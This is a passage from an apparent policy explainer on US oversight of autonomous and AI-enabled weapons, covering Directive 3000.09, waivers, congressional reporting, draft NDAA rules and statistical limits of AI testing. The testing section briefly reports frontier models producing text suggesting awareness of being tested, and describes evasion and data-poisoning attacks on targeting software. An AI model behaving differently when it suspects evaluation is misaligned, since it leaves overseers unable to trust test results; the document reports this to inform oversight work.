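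Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, would keep the existing categories but define them more precisely. Tan would still classify weapons by who selects the target, but thinks people use the terms loosely. Contractors describe their products in whatever terms help them win contracts, and commentators use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. Members of Congress cannot oversee weapons if they and the Pentagon mean different things by the same word, and governments that disagree about definitions struggle to agree on international rules.

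The argument over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, shows that technical facts alone are not enough to categorize a weapon. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

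Tan asks the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". Tan only doubts that "any armored vehicle" would qualify, but the directive's glossary already rules it out as such a group. Tan is right, however, that the text does not settle the case of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

Tan also wants the update to address what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. This brings Tan's position closer to Bondar and Mande's than the papers' titles suggest, although Tan asks the Pentagon to decide where such software belongs, a question on which Bondar and Mande have already taken a position.

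A wider definition would give senior officials more to review. CSIS names at least six American products that coordinate weapons or are meant to, including Maven, separate Army, Navy and Air Force projects, and the control software that two drone makers sell with their drones. If all six needed senior review and each changed substantially four times a year, the officials would have to make 48 decisions a year on software alone, because each change would need two approvals. They might delay updates, including those that fix dangerous faults. They might also approve updates with little scrutiny, or ask for waivers so often that the review had little effect.

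The broader version would also be hard to limit. A model that summarises intelligence reports and software that translates an intercepted phone call can both contribute to a strike. If the directive covered everything whose output might lead to a death, reviewers would spend much of their time on office tools.

The Pentagon could avoid most of this burden by applying the directive's testing, training and interface rules to any software that proposes people or objects for attack, and reserving senior review for systems that act without approval. Programmes would have to show how often the software's proposed targets are wrong, but the three officials would not have to read every update. The Senate's draft of the next defence bill instead regulates how the military uses AI. According to a June 2026 NOTUS report, the draft would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate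 levels of human judgment", whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

### What Congress has required

Commanders must follow the law of war even when they use software that falls outside the directive. The Pentagon's AI principles also apply to targeting software, but they have little effect if nobody checks whether programmes follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on Pentagon AI projects, some of them for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

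Congress has ordered a more systematic check in section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The section creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write one standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, the framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built a model, security, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for judging models that the Pentagon is thinking of buying, and a process for approving each proposed use.

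The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team must brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone, and it disbands at the end of 2030.

That timetable is slow for AI. Laboratories release new frontier models many times a year, so the models in use when the assessments are due may not exist yet. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is still buying AI. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave it 120 days to change its procurement processes so that it can bring in the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate that work with the team's guidelines, which are due much later.

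Section 1533 sets no performance thresholds. The team decides what counts as good enough, and it must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the "ultimate use case", which the section doesn't define. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress was partly right to leave thresholds out, because figures written into law go out of date and are hard to change, but they would have liked more guidance on what the team must consider.

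The duty to assess applies to "major" systems, which the section defines as having at least 500 users in the department each year. It excludes systems that serve only research, development, testing or evaluation and have not been deployed for operations. Maven, which several services use, should easily meet the threshold. So should a chatbot that thousands of staff use to draft emails, but a targeting tool that 40 officers use to approve 1,000 strikes would fall below it.

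The number of users is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out the people affected by a system's use. A user threshold does help keep the work manageable, and a fault in a widely used tool can do damage in many places at once. But small groups of specialists may well use the most powerful systems for the most consequential decisions. Basumallik and colleagues note that the section leaves unclear how far the framework will apply to systems below the threshold. The team could choose to assess a high-risk tool with few users, since it must consider risk, but the January 2028 deadline would not apply to that tool.

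### The White House policy that has yet to appear

Until June 2026, a presidential policy covered some of the military AI that falls outside Directive 3000.09. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out detailed rules under the memorandum. It required the government to comply with the law of war and human rights law when it used force "informed by AI systems". That wording covers software that advises a human, which the directive largely does not.

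The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It required risk assessment, testing and human oversight, among other minimum practices, for uses it classed as high-impact. It was executive policy, so the next president could cancel it without congressional approval.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", a phrase that most naturally includes the framework. The White House justified the change by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum endorses constitutional rights and privacy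 only in words.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for lawful use. These requirements apply to AI in general, including software that only recommends targets, but they are goals with no procedures for meeting them. The memorandum does not specify which uses need a risk assessment or who must approve them.

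NSPM-11 left those details to a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes the computers used for military command and intelligence. The policy must include reporting requirements and should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days to issue it, until 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which covers the cybersecurity of the same systems, sets out how that committee works. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex by 3 September and gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review.

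The government had not published a governance policy by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have issued one without making it public.

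## Who enforces the directive, and could Congress make it binding?

The Pentagon could cancel Directive 3000.09 as easily as President Trump cancelled NSM-25, because the directive is an order from the department's leaders to their own staff. Deputy secretaries of defense issued both versions, Ash Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023, and the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review. A programme manager who skips the review answers only to superiors in the Pentagon. Someone outside the department, such as a civilian injured by a weapon that nobody reviewed, can't sue to enforce the directive. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered a rewrite, likewise states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

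The three officials who conduct the review are therefore responsible for enforcing the directive. They have some independence because they don't run the programmes they judge, but they work for the same secretary as the people who run them.

### What is known about reviews and waivers

The Pentagon has disclosed even less about senior reviews since the 2023 revision than it did in 2019, when it said that no weapon had needed one. Officials repeatedly refused to discuss particular weapons during 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A spokesperson would not confirm whether this silence was official policy or give a reason for it.

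Two remarks suggest that the process is in use. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and that the details were not unclassified. Michael Horowitz called the directive's new working group a clearing house and mentioned "lots of conversations" about different systems. Neither remark shows that the three officials have approved a weapon, rejected one or sent one back for more tests.

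The 2019 answer is also hard to interpret. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, some leaders in the department had read the directive as a bureaucratic barrier to developing any autonomous systems. If programme managers kept a human operator in their designs to avoid the review, the directive had a large effect that wouldn't appear in a count of reviews. It might have prevented some dangerous weapons, or some that were more accurate than the alternative.

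The Pentagon has good reasons to hide how a weapon selects targets, since an enemy could use that knowledge to fool the weapon. Those reasons don't apply to yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers, which would reveal little about any one weapon but would at least show outsiders whether the three officials ever refuse approval.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to report to its oversight committees. Basumallik and colleagues trace how lawmakers added to these duties in successive defence bills. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must brief the committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.

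The latest duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which became law in December 2025. The Secretary of Defense must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or a successor to it. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. Section 1061 also requires the annual reports to cover legal reviews.

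The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary may attach a classified annex. This is a gain, because the Pentagon must now describe individual weapons in a document that members of Congress can discuss openly. However, the section does not require anyone to publish the notice.

Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review for a tank-hunting drone on 1 March 2027 and expects the waiver to last six months. The committees must hear of it by 31 March, by which time the drone may have spent four weeks in combat. They can ask questions or cut funding, but the law gives them no power to veto the waiver.

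In September the deputy secretary extends the waiver for two years. Section 1061 doesn't expressly require another notice, though lawyers could argue that an extension is a new waiver. Basumallik and colleagues warn that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports either, so the drone could keep flying without review while Congress believed the waiver had ended. They propose that the Pentagon notify the committees whenever a waiver outlasts its expected term and send regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

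Section 1061 also covers only waivers. If a service decides that its drone is semi-autonomous, or that an exemption applies, the drone needs no waiver and the Pentagon need not notify Congress under that section. The same would be true if a new directive widened the exemptions. Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about the new wording, but not necessarily about each weapon it exempted.

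Congress may also struggle to tell whether the Pentagon has obeyed an order. The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and Senator Jim Banks wrote in March to ask for a briefing. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether the committee existed, and the Pentagon was not required to report that it did.

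Lawmakers can put more pressure on officials by restricting their travel than by sending letters. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) points out that the Senate's defence bill for 2027 restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) limit travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development. Congress could impose the same penalty when a report on waivers is late.

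### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11's 90-day deadline for an updated directive fell on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year instead of every ten years. According to the White House text, the update should account for rapidly changing AI capabilities and ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

The memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should loosen or tighten the rules. The update must follow a general policy that directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. Officials could cite that policy to argue either that the second approval is a needless delay or that more testing is needed.

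A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth objecting to the "compressed" timetable. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes the letter at length. Gallego doubted that the Pentagon had analysed how changes might increase the risks to its own troops. Weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and a country that hosts American forces might then close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy who understood this could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon.

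Gallego asked how the new directive would guard against these risks, including those from software that only recommends targets. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

The argument should matter even to someone who has no moral objection to autonomous weapons, since it concerns American soldiers and bases. But it is an argument against weaker safeguards, which the memorandum doesn't order. Ninety days may be enough to settle definitions that specialists have argued over for years, but it is much less likely to be enough to work out how often a new class of weapon would hit the wrong target.

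No revision of the 2023 directive had appeared in public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it, in which case it would still have to brief the congressional committees within 30 days.

When a revision appears, small wording changes could matter more than any new statement of principle. The Pentagon could exempt many drones from review by broadening "specific target group" to include a type of vehicle. It could also drop one of the two approvals, or lower the standard of "sufficient confidence" in testing.

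### What the House and Senate would put into law

Both chambers of Congress address the subject in their drafts of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The House version would require the Pentagon to write better rules, while the Senate version contains many of the rules itself.

The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Section 231 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would add a pilot programme on technology for proving which person authorised a consequential action. These provisions would help investigators after a mistake, but they specify less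 about what the weapon must be able to do.

The Senate text is much more detailed. It largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. It would make the existing review process law and add to several of the directive's requirements:

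| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", undefined | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" |
| Stopping a weapon | It breaks off or asks for input if it can't finish within the set time and area | Operators can supervise it and intervene or terminate; a fail-safe allows manual control |
| Records | Technology and data sources are open to audit | The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets |
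| Testing | Tests give "sufficient confidence" | The law sets criteria, and the operational test office must ensure that systems work as anticipated |
| Failures | No central register | A repository records failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI and autonomy may not make the decision to launch or detonate |

The requirement on stopping a weapon could change designs the most. The directive permits a drone that hunts tanks under heavy jamming, out of contact with any operator, provided it breaks off when its allotted time ends. If the Senate's wording means that an operator must be able to intervene throughout the attack, that drone would be illegal. It could be legal if an automatic shut-off counts as a method of termination and the duty to allow supervision applies only while the link works. The Pentagon would have a strong reason to choose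 the second reading, because the military wants autonomy partly to cope with jammed radio links.

Better records would help when people disagree about the cause of a disaster. After the mistaken strike on the Iranian girls' school, which killed 175 people, there was speculation that Anthropic's model Claude was involved. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the technology scholar Kevin Baker instead blamed the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it. He argued that old information led Maven to target the school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. A log of the data and reasoning behind the target would help investigators test this account. If operators had reported near misses, a register of them might have revealed other outdated entries before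 anyone died.

The proposed nuclear ban would still allow software to choose or rank targets for a nuclear strike, as long as a person decided to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would forbid using AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that prohibition out.

Senator Mark Kelly, whose own bill supplied parts of the Senate text, wants the law to guarantee human responsibility for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's provision would effectively override NSPM-11 by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. They are partly right, because a statute outranks a presidential memorandum and any new directive would have to meet the Senate's standards. But the bill wouldn't require a person to approve every attack. Arms Control Today describes the bill as largely endorsing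 the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons, and the bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the same bill would create a combatant command for drones and promote AI agents "at scale and speed".

The Senate text also gives the operational test office a large job in a year when the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress funds the work, the new test criteria could leave programmes waiting for testers, or the office could approve them without careful review.

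### Where the bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take the bill up, short of the 60 votes it needed. The legislative record of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to begin debate on 27 July. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

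The two chambers must now agree on a single text. The watchdog group POGO (2026) noted in September that the Senate may enter those talks with only its committee's bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still calling for safeguards in the final act. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the defence spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorisation bill by its Senate number. No agreed text was public in early December, so the autonomy provisions could still change or be dropped.

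### Is a law better than a directive?

If Congress put the directive into law, the Secretary of Defense could no longer rewrite it alone. That matters more now that the White House wants a review every year. A drone can take five years to develop, so the rules might change several times before its second approval. A law would also last into the next administration.

A statute would not necessarily let outsiders enforce the rules. Congress would have to create a right to sue, and even then, American courts are reluctant to second-guess military decisions. Enforcement would still depend mainly on the congressional committees and the auditors who work for them. But they could cite a violation of law rather than just of policy, which would make it easier for lawmakers to withhold money.

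Opponents of codification can point to the directive's history. If the 2012 version had been law, the Navy would have needed an act of Congress to exempt defensive guns on uncrewed ships from review. The unattainable requirement that tests "ensure" correct behaviour would also have remained in force. Codification could also entrench vague wording. The Senate bill adopts "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fully defining it, and Congress may take years to amend a phrase that one official can clarify in a memo.

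The NDAA reduces this danger, since Congress passes one every year and can correct the last one's mistakes. But this year's votes show that a dispute over the war in Iran or the size of the budget could easily hold up a correction.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could codify all or part of the directive and let the Pentagon depart from it when necessary. They also suggest a sunset clause, under which the rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. Lawmakers would then have to review how the rules had worked, and outdated requirements would not stay in force just because no one had revisited them.

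A law with a two-year sunset clause would expire before many of the weapons begun under it reached their second approval. If Congress failed to renew it, those weapons would again be governed by whatever directive the Pentagon had by then. A company might delay a difficult test in the hope that the requirement would lapse.

Congress could avoid this by giving different parts of the law different lifespans. Test criteria depend on the technology and should expire soon. The duties to obtain two approvals, keep records of targeting decisions and report failures will be useful however the software changes, so they could be permanent.

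The waiver is the hardest part to write. The Senate text doesn't directly address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. Without a waiver, commanders who urgently needed a weapon would have to wait for the full review or break the law, but an unlimited waiver would let the deputy secretary exempt any weapon indefinitely, much as now. Congress could allow for emergencies and close the gap in section 1061 by making the waiver expire after six months and letting the deputy secretary renew it only by sending Congress a new notice with the weapon's test results and accident record.

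## How is an AI system tested, and how much can the tests show?

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it sets no number of trials, so programme offices and testers have to decide how much testing is enough for each weapon. This is hard with AI because some of the worst mistakes are rare, and showing that a mistake is rare takes a very large test.

### Which test rules are in force

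The main rules are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense's operational test office issued in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway. It deals with both operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does to its targets. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual in July 2026, with no changes. The two broader instructions on testing, 5000.98 and 5000.89, were still on the department's list of instructions in late August.

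The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year.

Programmes have guidebooks for developmental testing, which explain how to do what instructions and manuals require, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI, and the Defense Acquisition University's log listed no replacement for it as of April 2026. The Department of Defense (2025) completed a separate guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025.

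The chief digital and AI officer also issues guidance on testing AI. Manual 5000.101 refers testers to a "Responsible AI" toolkit for checking a system against the Pentagon's five ethical principles. The toolkit is part of the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan that lists 64 lines of work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, still treats the Pathway as the department's guidance, but notes that it leaves the work to the services and agencies. The Pentagon renamed the officer's office in November, but the staff kept the same mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

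### Testing the tank-hunting drone

A test programme starts with the conditions of use. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to define the "operational space", the full range of situations the system will face, and to collect evidence across all of it. For the tank-hunting drone, they might list five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six types of terrain, five distances, eight viewing angles and six degrees of camouflage. That makes 28,800 combinations, far too many to test in flight.

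Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual names, reduces the number of cases to test. Testers can choose fewer than a hundred that together include every pair of conditions, such as snow with low sun. They will find many faults that appear when two conditions coincide, but they may miss a fault that needs three, and they will not learn how often the drone fails. The Pentagon's developmental test office acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

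Next, testers run the recognition software by itself on pictures. A model can score well on pictures it learned from and badly on new ones, so the manual separates the data by purpose. Developers use training pictures to teach the model, validation pictures to adjust the training process, and a shared test set to measure the finished product. Testers keep another set that the company never sees. This independent set must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs, and testers should add to it over time.

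The independent set must not contain any item from the other sets. However, two video frames taken a second apart count as different items even though they show almost the same thing. If one is in the training set and the other in the independent set, the software can score well by recognising a scene it was trained on. Testers can avoid this by taking the independent set from separate flights over separate places.

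Simulation then covers situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a drone losing its radio link above a column of refugees. The manual calls for a mix of live testing with real equipment in the field, virtual testing with real people in simulators, and constructive testing with computer models of both. A simulator can run thousands of attacks overnight, but if simulated camouflage netting reflects light differently from real netting, all of them contain the same error. The manual therefore requires testers to validate the simulation too.

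Engineers often have to compress a model to fit it on a drone's small computer, and compression can change the model's answers. The manual tells testers to consider this effect when they move the trained model to its planned hardware. One common method, "hardware in the loop", connects the drone's actual computer to a simulator that feeds it artificial video. This can expose delays as well as wrong answers. A drone flying at 40 metres a second travels an extra 20 metres if its computer takes half a second longer than expected to process a picture.

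In operational trials, soldiers use the complete system. The manual requires testers to measure how often the system does its job correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. Testers must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. For the drone, testers could secretly feed in a false target and time how long operators take to call off the attack.

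A system that does well in the laboratory can still do poorly in such trials. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

The trials also need a team to play the enemy, which can put out decoys, jam the radio link and cover tanks with new netting. The manual's live-fire rules add attacks on the AI itself. These include evasion, in which the enemy feeds the software input that fools it, and data poisoning, in which the enemy corrupts the data that developers train or test it on.

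Testing continues after a system is fielded. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the developmental test office, urge the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that runs from the start of a system's life rather than as a single event. The manual requires test organisations to help detect "data drift", a change in the data a system receives, and to support ways of switching the system off or returning it to an earlier version. A monitor can detect that the drone's pictures look different from the test pictures. Checking whether the drone's answers have become less accurate is harder, because in combat nobody may be able to check what it hit.

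### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the drone makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If it has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by looking for the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

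For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. As a shortcut, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The bound means that a drone with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 299 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the drone has a 95% chance of being safe.

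The Army's requirement in the opening example allowed the drone to mistake a civilian lorry for a tank no more than once in a thousand sightings. To show this, testers need 2,995 sightings of civilian lorries without a mistake. If the requirement had to hold separately in three types of terrain, by day and by night, and at two distances, testers would need 2,995 sightings for each of 12 sets of conditions, or 35,940 in total.

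A good drone can also fail such a test. If it mistakes one lorry in 10,000, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 sightings. The testers could plan from the start to allow one mistake, but they would then need about 4,740 sightings to support the same conclusion. A strict safety requirement therefore raises costs partly because it takes so much testing to prove that a safe weapon meets it.

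### Why half the alarms can be false

A low error rate can still produce many wrong targets if real targets are rare. Suppose the software follows 10,000 objects, which the military calls tracks, and 1% of them are hostile. The software is 99% accurate on both hostile and harmless tracks:

| | Marked hostile | Marked harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Actually harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
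| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

Of the 198 tracks marked hostile, 99 are harmless, so half of the alarms are false. The software rarely marks a harmless track as hostile, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1.

Manual 5000.101 requires test strategies to include three measures that separate these effects. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 99% here. Recall, the share of hostile tracks that the software finds, is also 99%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is only 50%. Accuracy is the least informative of the three here, since software that never marked anything as hostile would also score 99%.

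Precision depends on how common tanks are where testers measure it. On a test range with equal numbers of tanks and lorries, the same software would have a precision of 99%. Testers who report that figure without stating the mix of vehicles will badly mislead a commander who plans to use the drone where tanks are rare.

If 1% of tracks are hostile and only one alarm in a hundred may be false, the software can wrongly mark no more than about one harmless track in 10,000 as hostile. Demonstrating that rate takes almost 30,000 trials without a false alarm. A precision of 50%, meaning half the alarms are false, would be disastrous in a drone that attacks without approval. But it may be acceptable if the software only tells an officer where to look, since it has reduced 10,000 tracks to 198 and the officer can check each one with another sensor.

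### Why these figures are optimistic for AI

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, but sightings from one flight share the same weather, camera and often the same lorry. Suppose testers record 3,000 sightings without a failure, 30 on each of 100 flights. Survey statisticians correct for similar observations by dividing their number by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of sightings per flight and *r* runs from 0, if results within a flight are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. If *r* is 0.5, the 3,000 sightings count as about 194 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%.

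The trials must also resemble real use. If every lorry on the test range has an empty flatbed, more flights over it will not show how the software handles lorries carrying long pipes that look like gun barrels. If a tenth of the lorries in the war zone carry such pipes, and the software mistakes 5% of those for tanks, its overall error rate is at least 0.5%, five times the Army's limit.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the software's weak points. Random trials might have one chance in 100,000 of including a paint pattern that hides a tank, but once the enemy discovers the pattern, it can paint every tank that way. The failure rate in random trials therefore doesn't limit how often the system could fail against an enemy who chooses the conditions. Test teams that play the enemy can find some of these tricks, but if one team finds none, another team or a longer test still might.

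Updates can invalidate old test results. Retrained software is in effect a new product, and the 2,995 clean sightings came from the earlier version. The manual warns that developers can get different models even when they train repeatedly on the same data, because training involves chance.

Frequent updates also give a supplier more opportunities to pass by luck. Suppose a company submits 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and testers put each through 299 fresh trials. The chance that at least one version passes every trial is about 64%. Testers should therefore report how many versions failed before one passed.

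Despite these problems, even a small test can catch a bad system. Tests are much better at exposing frequent failures than at ruling out rare ones. A drone that fails 20% of the time has only about a one in 800 chance of completing 30 trials without a failure.

### When must the drone be tested again?

Under Manual 5000.101, each programme manager has to set the criteria that will trigger more testing after fielding. The manual gives no fixed rule, such as a new operational test after every retraining. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will check again as sensors, data and threats change, and include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or surroundings. Test plans must also state when and how often developers retrain the model, and which regression tests follow. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work.

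For weapons, Directive 3000.09 also requires retesting critical safety features after any change and repeating the senior review after a substantial change.

Letting each programme decide which changes trigger further testing makes sense, because correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen does not justify months of test flights. But the programme manager, who wants the update in the field, also writes the criteria for delaying it. Some programmes have an outside check, because those on the operational test office's oversight list must submit their test documents for review and approval.

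The Army could run every new version of the drone's software on the independent pictures. This takes little time, and under the manual, testers should already automate as much as possible. The Army could require new flights if the results changed noticeably or if the update added a new type of target. The pictures would have to remain secret, and testers would have to keep adding new ones. Otherwise the company could gradually fit its software to the test, and the collection would become outdated as camouflage changed.

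### What is different about frontier models?

Manual 5000.101 does not cover generative AI, which includes frontier models, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The operational test office wrote it mainly for supervised learning, the kind that trains the drone on labelled photographs, and intends to extend it when test methods for other kinds mature. The Pentagon has already used Claude, a frontier model, through the Maven system to propose targets in the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

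Testers can decide whether a picture shows a tank, but failure is much harder to define for a model that summarises intelligence reports, since a summary can contain only true statements and still leave out the fact that matters most. Results on one task also do not carry over to another. A model's record of summarising 299 reports without a serious mistake is not evidence of how well it ranks targets, and a user can give the same model a new task just by typing a different request.

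New versions of AI models arrive quickly, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models make the approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. The January 2026 AI strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Suppose testers want to show that a model makes serious errors in one task less than once in a thousand answers. They would have to check 2,995 answers. If each took an analyst half an hour, the work would take about 1,500 hours, or a month of working days for nine analysts. Testing twenty tasks in the same time would take about 170 analysts for each new model. Other software can check answers faster, but it would need to be tested too.

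Kane and Chaudhry also note that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models. They fear that fluent answers with precise coordinates will lead operators to trust a model too much. They also warn that if no one has worked out how a model fails, operators may learn to distrust it and stop using it. Inadequate testing could therefore defeat the purpose of fast adoption as well as endanger people.

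The buyer often has limited access to a frontier model. The manual tells testers to help programme managers write contracts that secure access to the training data, the model's parameters and details of how the developers trained it. A frontier laboratory may well refuse. Without the training data, testers cannot rule out that the model learned from their test questions.

Testers can reduce this risk by writing questions that no laboratory has seen. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The government also has a voluntary programme for testing companies' models, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, has a key role. A senior NSA official said in August that the agency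 wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

A buyer who uses a model over a network may not know when the supplier has changed it, and so may not know when to retest it. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Which changes count as material is open to dispute, because a small change to a model's instructions can greatly change its answers.

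In 2026 evaluations, some frontier models produced text suggesting that they might be in a test, which makes it harder to predict their behaviour in real use from their behaviour in tests.

### The test methods the White House ordered

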